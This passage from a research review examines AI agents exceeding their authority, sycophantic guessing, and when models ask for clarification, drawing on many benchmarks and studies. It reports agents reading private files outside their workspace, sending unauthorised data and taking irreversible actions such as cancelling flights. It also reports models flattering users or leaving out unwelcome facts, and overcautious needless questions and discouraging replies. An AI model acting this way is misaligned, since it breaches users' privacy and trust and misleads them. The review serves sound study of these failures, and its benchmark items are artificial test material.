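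A model can also overreach because it is struggling with a task. In one run, a user asked for the current quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and eventually ran out of steps. A more capable model might have found the figure and stopped.

Results from *OverAct* suggest the opposite relationship. DeepSeek-v3 had the least excess but also completed the fewest tasks, apparently because it used too few tools of any kind. GLM-5.2 completed the most tasks, and its excess was among the largest. A model that does little will seldom exceed its authority, so a low rate of overreach does not always indicate good judgement.

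UnderSpecBench can separate how often a model acts from how often it oversteps when it does. DeepSeek-V4 overstepped in 46.3% of its runs, against 27.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. When they acted, both overstepped 55.8% of the time, so the whole difference comes from how often they acted. Haiku held back more as the target became vaguer, acting in 65.3% of runs with an exact target and 36.4% with the vaguest, while DeepSeek acted in more than 80% at every level. DeepSeek may therefore have been better at judging what was authorised, since it overstepped no more often than Haiku when it acted, even though more of its actions followed vague instructions. A more capable model could likewise have better judgement than its predecessor and still overreach more often, because it holds back less.

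*FORTIS* (2026) addresses scale most directly. It tests agents from five model families on "skills", which are packaged instructions for a type of job. Some of its tasks give the model a document that states in plain language what the skill may and may not do. Failure rates across the families still ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%, and more capable models did not consistently do better. The paper concludes that scale "redistributes failure". Because the document stated the limits, these failures are not mainly failures to infer them. In the OverEager scenarios, by contrast, a stated limit nearly eliminated overreach. Models may find it easier to keep track of a short passage in the request than a clause in a long document.

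### Who decides what was authorised?

Any measured rate of overreach depends on someone's judgement of where the user's permission ended. For AuthorizationBench, GLM 5.3 wrote the contracts from the original cases and GPT-5.6 Sol checked them. Both models then took the test. GLM 5.3 had the highest rate of overreach, so writing the contracts gave it no obvious advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, and it might have benefited from limits that matched its own reading of what was authorised. Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks and found nearly all of them well designed.

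Even with a contract, people and models can disagree about what an agent is authorised to do. In one task, a musician asks an agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent. The contract forbids sending the full export of the musician's records, which contains private set lists and access codes. The agent sent the dates with the venue, city and ticket tier, and a short memo. A human checker considered the extra details unauthorised, while the model that scored the runs accepted them as context. The model's verdict seems closer to agency law, which lets an agent do what is incidental to the task, since a booking agent could do little with dates alone. Such disagreements were rare, as the checker and the model agreed on 97 of 100 runs.

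The OverEager benchmark uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. This makes its scores reproducible, but the rules can't recognise reasonable exceptions. Two people reviewed 50 runs and disagreed with 6 of the rules' 25 flags, mostly or entirely because a rule misfired in one type of scenario. They had seen the rules' results first, which would have made them more likely to agree. *SNARE* counts even changes that the user would have accepted. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring recognises only one safe action per task, so it can count a defensible alternative as a violation.

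Errors in the other direction are harder to detect. AuthorizationBench checks only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so an agent passes if it oversteps in a way nobody anticipated.

A more basic objection is that the benchmarks may draw the limits more narrowly than users would. In the survey by Tobia and colleagues, only 8% of people thought that the babysitter's trip to the amusement park violated the parent's instruction. This objection is weakest for AuthorizationBench's 44 original tasks, because in each underlying case someone had already thought the action went too far. The other 242 tasks are synthetic variations. Researchers could test whether the benchmarks' limits match what people mean by showing the runs to people who give agents such instructions and asking which actions the instructions permitted.

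## Sycophantic guessing

*Sycophantic guessing* means filling a gap in a request with whatever will please the person, when the evidence suggests they meant something else. Suppose a student attaches a scholarship application and asks, "is my essay ready to send?" The essay reads well, but one paragraph doesn't answer the question on the form. She may want the model to check the essay, or she may have finished it and want reassurance. If the deadline is a week away and she has asked for criticism of every earlier draft, she probably wants a check. In that case, a model that tells her the essay is wonderful because she would enjoy hearing it has guessed sycophantically.

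Other evidence could make the reassuring reply correct. If she says that her tutor has approved the final version, that the website closes in five minutes and that she is terrified, she is probably asking for encouragement. She would still want to know if the essay named the wrong university.

A model can also interpret her request correctly and still flatter her in the answer. If it infers that she wants her writing checked, identifies the weak paragraph and praises it anyway, it is being dishonest rather than misjudging what she meant. Most research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, concerns answers like this.

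### Taste, agreement and permission

Pleasing someone is often part of doing what they meant. If the student likes short, plain sentences, a model can please her by editing the essay in that style. Her taste is good evidence of the edit she wants, but not of whether the paragraph answers the question on the form.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the essay is ready, "yes" is the right answer, however much she hoped to hear it.

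Warmth is harder to classify, because a model can be kind while still telling the student that her paragraph needs work. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) defines *social sycophancy* as excessively preserving a user's "face", the self-image the user wants to keep. Its benchmark checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed the ELEPHANT checks, but most failed FIGS's own test of whether a reply gives the validation the situation deserves.

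An agent can overreach without flattering the user, as when it rewrites a paragraph and submits her essay without permission. A model that wrongly tells her the essay is ready flatters her but does nothing she didn't permit. An agent that submits the essay because she would be delighted to find it done makes both errors.

### Two tests

A *swap test* can detect sycophantic guessing by changing the person's stated identity or opinion, keeping the task fixed and checking whether the model's interpretation changes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this approach to test feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They asked five AI assistants to comment on a text, then asked again after adding a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the poem". The assistants often gave more positive feedback on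 the same text after these remarks, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends this kind of comparison for sycophancy tests in general.

The swap test is less conclusive for gaps in instructions than for questions of fact. A user's opinion doesn't change a fact, but it can be the best available evidence of what the user means. If the finance manager remarks that last year's quarterly reports are useless, an agent should become more willing to count them among "the old reports". The researcher therefore has to change a detail that doesn't affect the meaning of the instruction. For example, if the student adds that she is proud of her essay, the model may soften its tone, but it should still mention the paragraph.

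A guess passes a *disclosure test* if the person would endorse it once they saw that the model had made it. Most applicants would accept being told, "I assumed you wanted British spelling, because you're applying to Leeds," but few would be happy to hear, "I assumed you wanted encouragement, so I didn't mention that your third paragraph misses the question."

The student has to know what the guess left out, because otherwise she might approve of the reply only because it flattered her. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. In rare cases the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and these people at first rated them positively. If the student learns about the paragraph and still says she would have preferred the encouragement, the model guessed correctly, though her answer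 may depend on whether she has won the scholarship by then.

### Early evidence on size

The claim that larger models are more sycophantic goes back to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models agreed with the user more often, up to 52 billion parameters. Later papers give different accounts of what the study found about training on human feedback. According to one, this training did not reduce sycophancy and sometimes increased it, while according to another, it had no effect either way.

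Wei, Huang and colleagues ran the same questions on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). Scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8%, and scaling from 62 to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning increased agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model. When the prompt left out the user's opinion, the models had no particular preference for the answers that matched it.

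These questions have no correct answer, so a model can agree with the user without contradicting any fact it has learned. Wei and colleagues therefore added false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of the tuned models rejected these nearly every time when the user expressed no view. But all the models tended to accept the sums when the user endorsed them, including those that could recognise the error.

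The trend did not hold for every model. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues found no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Google's Bard, possibly because of extra training or hidden instructions. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one set of the Perez questions on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, whereas later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

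### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

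Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI describes such updates as new rounds of tuning, so a larger network is unlikely to be the cause. The episode is good evidence that a change in training can make a model much more sycophantic within one release. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was responsible, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

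### Whether the early trend still holds

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the broadest comparison of later models. The researchers sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user faces a decision, such as how to invest some money, and leans one way or the other. The researchers counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting considerations has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. The estimate makes a rise of more than about 1.5 points a year unlikely. In three models run at both their lowest and highest reasoning effort, the share differed by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

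Release date is an imperfect proxy for size because newer models include small ones. Still, the best models became far more capable over those years. If capability reliably made models more sycophantic, sycophancy should have increased over the same period unless developers were working to reduce it.

Anthropic built training scenarios from the ways users press Claude to agree with them about relationships. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject, and that it improved on other subjects too. The test used conversations in which earlier Claude models had behaved sycophantically, which may make any newer model look better. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new scenarios, because much else changed between the two models.

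In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are unduly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model that has learned to avoid pleasing answers can misread a request too, for instance by giving the terrified student a list of criticisms five minutes before the deadline.

Sycophancy can be common even when its trend is flat. In a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, people who read requests for personal advice endorsed the user's behaviour 39% of the time, while 11 AI models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. These figures come from a Korean article, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), which also explains why the gap is in percentage points, although English-language reports wrote "49% more often".

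Results on model size conflict. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small open models that score pictures of fantasy characters and found that the larger ones were less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy). However, the reported statistics imply only about six models, and a small model that gives unearned high scores may be poor at judging pictures rather than sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) still describes sycophancy as tending to rise with scale, but it relies on earlier studies, including those by Perez and Wei. Sycophancy did rise with size in some earlier models, but that trend no longer supports a general claim that larger models are more sycophantic.

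### How approval can reward a pleasing guess

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that training a model on raters' approval increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are a larger share of the highly rated answers than of all the model's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 replies to the student, of which 30 only reassure her and 70 mention the paragraph. If 5 of the 10 best-rated replies only reassure her, training on the ratings will make such replies more common. If only 2 do, it will make them less common. The outcome depends on what the raters notice, and a rater who hasn't compared the essay with the form won't know that the reply leaves out a problem.

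Evidence that people prefer agreeable answers is consistent but modest. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed the odds much, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected more strongly for answers that a model of human preferences rated highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

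Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma had used, 8.6 in a second and 1.5 in a third. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in the dataset built from an open website where users vote on models, but −2.3 in one that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge.

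People also don't want unlimited flattery. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed a validating chatbot more than a challenging one and were more eager to use it again, but felt they learned more from the challenging one. In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants found an exaggeratedly sycophantic version of a chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The two results are compatible if people like about as much validation as current chatbots give.

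Most sycophancy may not begin with training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from three open families after each stage of training. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Pretraining only | After training on sample responses | After preference training | Final model |
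|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest increase, on the ELEPHANT test, came at an earlier stage, when developers trained the models on sample responses. Part of that increase may be politeness, because of how the test scores warmth. The results also don't rule out people's approval as a cause, because developers often have existing models write the sample responses, and those models may have learned from people's ratings.

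Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that studies disagree partly because they count only changed answers. A model changes its answer to the one a user suggests only if

push ≥ gap,

where the gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the user's wrong answer 20%, a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Another gives them 90% and 5%, a gap of about 2.9. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although both gave the user's opinion the same weight. A more capable model could therefore look less sycophantic merely because it is surer of its facts. That would be little help with the student's request, where the model may have no firm reading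 to defend.

Yao and colleagues found that models already defer to claims in a prompt after pretraining, and defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The models mostly didn't give way to a bare "I don't think that's right" until later training. Yang's pretrained models did give way often, but they were challenged with as many as four increasingly elaborate arguments, so the two studies may have measured different things.

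### Knowing the user better

Wei and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that larger models might agree with users more because they are better at identifying which answer matches the user's opinion. On this account, training on approval gives a model the incentive to please, and inferring the user's views more accurately helps it find the pleasing answer. For example, a weak model might praise every essay, while a stronger one could tell from a student's messages that she is proud of her opening and worried about her grammar, and compliment both.

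Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some support for this. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. But a conversation with a different person also raised it, so the models' knowledge of the user can't be the only cause. A long analytical text lowered it slightly, so prompt length can't explain the increase.

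The same skill can help a model infer what the user would want on reflection. A model that understands the student well can infer that she cares more about winning the scholarship than having a pleasant evening. Anthropic's account of personal guidance describes a user who asked whether some text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Its answer was less flattering because it drew on more of what the user had said. Anthropic reports that both Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview were better at looking beyond a user's initial framing.

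This is a developer's description of selected conversations with models it had trained to resist pressure, so it shows only that better understanding can reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more models and found that extra information about the user made things worse on average. The flat trend across releases fits either view, since a growing ability to please could be offsetting better training. How a model uses its knowledge of the user probably depends on whether its training rewarded the reply she liked or the one she would have endorsed after seeing the problem.

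### From opinions to instructions

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests involving opinions, factual questions, feedback and personal advice. Few of the tests give an incomplete instruction and check how the model fills the gap. A direct test might have a manager ask for a summary of "how my project went". Her earlier messages show that the board wants to know about delays and overspending, but she also mentions how proud she is of the launch. A model that leaves out the overspending has interpreted the request in a way that pleases her, though its summary may contain no false or flattering sentences. Graders who look for agreement or praise could miss the omission.

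The results for opinions might still carry over. Wei and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes models more sycophantic because its examples don't distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions. If so, a model might treat the manager's pride in the launch as a request to write mostly about it.

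## When to ask instead of guessing

If the model asks, a manager who wants a summary for her board can say in a few words whether to include the overspending. Asking can keep the model from guessing whatever would please her. It may also prevent overreach, since agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority less often. But answering interrupts her work, so a model should ask only when a wrong guess is likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify that.

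### Weighing a question against a wrong guess

Suppose a model's guess about a gap is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and a question costs her c and settles the matter. A right guess costs nothing, so the expected cost of guessing is (1 − p)L. The model should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

Losses can be measured in any unit, such as minutes of the user's time. Suppose a question takes 2 minutes. A weaker model guesses right 70% of the time, on a task where a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes, so its expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes. A stronger model guesses right 95% of the time, but on a larger task where a wrong guess wastes 200 minutes, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 minutes. Both models should ask, and asking saves more time with the stronger one. On the weaker model's task, the stronger model would lose only half a minute on average by guessing,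 so it should not ask.

Under the same rule, a model should guess only if its confidence is at least 1 − c/L, which is 80% for the smaller task and 99% for the larger one.

A model that applies the rule correctly can still ask too seldom if it overestimates p. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes and a question takes 2, the model should guess only when it is at least 90% sure. A model that is right 80% of the time but estimates p at 95% will guess, losing 4 minutes on average instead of the 2 a question would take. L is also hard for a model to estimate, because the user usually knows better what a lost file is worth.

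Asking a question has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to type a reply. *LHAW* lists the interruption, the delay while the work waits for an answer, and the trust an agent loses by asking too often. Anthropic suggests an informal version of the rule, which is that a model should check only when different readings would lead to materially different work.

### When the answer may be wrong

The building game that Bila and colleagues designed has an exact threshold, because a correct structure always earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and a question costs 5. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, worked out when their own builder should ask:

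- average score from guessing: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- score from asking, if the answer is always right: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking and guessing have the same expected score when the probability of guessing correctly, p, is 0.75. The general rule gives the same figure, because a question loses the builder 5 points and a wrong structure scores 20 points less than a right one, so the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Only for Literal Lisa's omissions does p fall below this threshold, so the builder should ask only about those.

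The threshold for guessing falls if answers are unreliable. If asking leads to the right structure with probability q, it scores 20q − 15 on average, and the builder should guess whenever p is above q − 0.25. In Whitten and colleagues' version, another language model answered the questions. It was given the coordinates of the finished structure but not the instruction, so when the builder asked "How many blocks should be in the stack?", it could not tell which stack the builder meant. Such generic questions got a wrong answer 23% of the time. With q = 0.77, the threshold drops to 0.52.

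When the number of blocks is missing, the builder can guess it correctly about 65% of the time, and guessing scores 3 points on average. Asking scores 5 if the answer is reliable, but a generic question scores only 0.4, which makes guessing the better choice. Whitten and colleagues solved the problem by having the builder mention the colour of the blocks, which let the other model find the right stack.

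In general, a model should ask when (q − p)L > c, where p is the chance of being right by guessing, q is the chance of being right after asking, L is the harm from being wrong, and c is the burden of asking. People sometimes give wrong answers, which keeps q below 1. For instance, a manager may misremember what a folder contains or misread a hurried question. If she doesn't know the answer, the question takes up her time and the model still has to guess.

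### Noticing a gap and asking about it

To follow the rule, a model has to notice the gap, ask a useful question and use the reply. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these steps separately on agents that repair software. It started with 500 reports of real software problems that human reviewers had judged complete. GPT-4o then wrote a vaguer summary of each, without details such as error messages, and a simulated user used the full report to answer the agents' questions.

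In one experiment, each agent received either a full report or a vague one. A neutral prompt told agents they could ask questions if anything was unclear, while a stronger prompt told them that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked needlessly about a full report and how often it failed to ask about a vague one.

| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt |
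|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly every report, complete or not, so its questions are weak evidence that it had noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it repairs software about as well as Sonnet 4 when the report is complete. Being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will ask for missing information. The summaries were vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

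In another experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Haiku 3.5 is smaller than Sonnet 3.5 and solved fewer problems overall, but it reached about the same percentage. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the ability to use answers doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

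The Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately and needed 6.0 questions per problem to get about as much information as Sonnet 4 got from 4.0. Reading the code first puts little burden on the user and can raise p enough to make a question unnecessary.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given just the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only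 about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer.

The models may have been worse at recognising ambiguity than these figures suggest. Most identified clear questions less accurately than ambiguous ones, so they succeeded partly by tending to call questions ambiguous. Answering without asking is also often reasonable for trivia, where a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best. Still, the results show that a model's answer to "is this ambiguous?" doesn't reliably predict whether it will ask for clarification.

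### Guessing before the details arrive

A model can also guess too early, when the user was about to supply the missing detail. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2026) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one task, the user asks how much profit a friend made from selling his home, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

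Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when models received an instruction one piece at a time than when they received it whole. When they received all the pieces together in a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from luck. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. They tended to propose a full solution too early, filling in unknown details with assumptions, and then rely on it even after the user had supplied the real details.

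Weak and strong models declined by similar proportions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters kept 62.5% of its original performance and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, kept 64.1% and 60.8%. Laban and colleagues caution that weaker models start from lower scores and so have less room to fall, which may hide some advantage of the stronger ones. They tested no model newer than mid-2025.

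These results suggest that L can be larger than it looks, because correcting the mistaken detail may not repair the work if the model keeps relying on its first answer. Warning the models that details would arrive over several messages improved scores by only about 1%, and Laban and colleagues advise users to start again with every requirement in one message. However, the simulated user provided each detail whether or not the model asked, so the experiment tested models' ability to wait for details more than their ability to ask for them.

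### How newer models respond to costs and stakes

The late-2025 models tested in *LHAW* differ greatly in how often they ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from ordinary agent tasks to create 285 incomplete versions, and let the agents question a simulated user. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least once.

| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Software repair |
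|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking more often did not always help more. On the tasks with online tools, questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked far more of them. On software repair, though, questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%. The table also shows no consistent effect of model size. Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper of Google's two models, asked less often than Gemini 3 Pro on two kinds of task and more often on the third.

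In *LHAW*, agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a detail. They sometimes noticed the gap more easily when the detail was removed entirely.

Models can adjust how often they ask questions when a prompt indicates how burdensome they are. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Questions added 25.6 points to its progress score with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. But the supervisor prompt also included an instruction not to guess, and the executive prompt included one to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so the model may have just followed these instructions without considering the burden. Bila and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pilot of the building game, where models asked about almost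 every incomplete instruction when there was no penalty for asking.

There is less evidence that models respond to the stakes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in which the right response was sometimes to refuse or ask. About half the tasks required an action that changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest required only a report. The models declined to proceed in 63% of responses on the first kind and 62% on the second. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested were similarly insensitive to how far a mistake could spread. Under the expected-cost rule, higher stakes should make a model ask more often, unless it is also more confident in its guess.

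The timing of a question also matters. Seven of the models in *AgentAbstain* cancelled a user's flight before they detected that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, and by then asking the user could not prevent the loss.

### Stating an assumption and proceeding

A model can also state its assumption and continue, which lets the user correct it without having to answer a question first. Let s be the cost of reading the statement and R the cost of redoing the work if the assumption is wrong. The expected cost is then

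s + (1 − p)R.

On the weaker model's task from earlier, suppose that reading the statement takes half a minute and that the user notices a wrong assumption early enough to fix it in 3 minutes. If the model states its assumption, the expected time lost is 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4 minutes, less than with a silent guess (3) or a question (2). On the larger task, suppose the action is irreversible, so the correction comes too late and R is the full 200 minutes. The expected time lost is then 0.5 + 0.05 × 200 = 10.5 minutes, more than with either alternative.

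When the research agents that Wen and colleagues studied recognised a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, the reports from these runs lost more quality than those from runs where the agents showed no sign of recognising a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents overlook mild gaps, where the obvious guess is often right, and recognise the serious ones. If so, stating the assumption did not make the reports worse, but the agents carried on in the cases where they had most reason to ask.

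The researchers scored the finished reports, so they did not measure whether the stated assumptions helped anyone correct a mistake. A user who finds a wrong assumption stated in a long report can at least rerun the search with a better question. If the report doesn't state its assumptions, the user has little warning that one is wrong, because citations supported the claims about as well in reports on incomplete questions as in reports on complete ones.

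### The cost of asking too much

A model that always asks would get a perfect score on a test with only incomplete instructions. *AgentAbstain* avoids this by giving each task two versions. One is sound, and the other contains a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The agent has to complete the first version and refuse or ask on the second. If it stops to ask a needless question on the sound version, it fails the pair.

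The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the 263 pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped, so they acted wrongly more often than they stopped wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only exception. It stopped correctly 79.0% of the time but completed only 76.5% of the sound tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly 65.4% of the time and completed 90.5%. Their overall scores were almost the same. Under the expected-cost rule, Opus would suit work where mistakes are serious, and Gemini work where they are minor. Some of Opus's failures on sound tasks were probably ordinary mistakes, so its completion rate does not measure how often it asked needlessly.

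Models' ability to complete the sound version of a task was nearly unrelated to whether they stopped on the unsound version. If anything, models that completed the sound version were slightly less likely to stop on the unsound one. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

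Other benchmarks record needless questions more directly. In *LHAW*, a grader model judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. Needless questions can also reduce accuracy. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a small model on a benchmark of questions about company accounts. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.18 when they told it to ask a question before every answer and 0.31 when it always answered immediately.

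### Training a model to ask

Since prompting alone produced too many questions or vague ones, Li and colleagues developed a training method called CIGAsk. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each query and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the query means. The reward has three parts:

reward = accuracy of the final answer + 0.3 × (information gained from each reply) + bonus for asking at the right time

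The second part teaches the model *how* to ask. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

information gained = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

One query in the benchmark, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", refers to a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. An untrained model responded, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the query, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model responded with a question about which period the user meant. The user specified 2019, and the model answered correctly.

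Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8. The information gained is log 2, or about 0.69, so the reward for the question is 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21. A reply that repeats the query leaves the probability at 0.4, so the reward is zero.

The third part of the reward teaches the model *when* to ask, using labels that mark each training query as ambiguous or clear:

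| Query | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

With these numbers, if a model assigns probability a to a query being ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) and answering earns −0.3a. Asking is therefore better when a is above one third. Taken alone, the bonus favors asking even about some queries that are probably clear.

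The results fit this. Before the reinforcement learning, the model never asked for clarification. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter version asked on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones, and its answers scored 0.80. Only about 16% of the benchmark's queries are ambiguous, so if the test queries had the same proportion, roughly six in ten of the queries it asked about were clear. It was more selective on two other sets of trivia questions, asking on 5.6% of one and 9.4% of the other.

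Both added rewards were necessary. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries. Without the reward for information, it still asked often, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

The larger of the two models learned to distinguish ambiguous queries from clear ones better. The 3-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 53.9% of ambiguous queries and 17.9% of clear ones, a difference of 36 percentage points. The difference for the larger model was 61 points. This is a fair comparison of size because both models came from the same family and received the same training. But it covers only two small models, each trained once, and the simulated user always cooperated.

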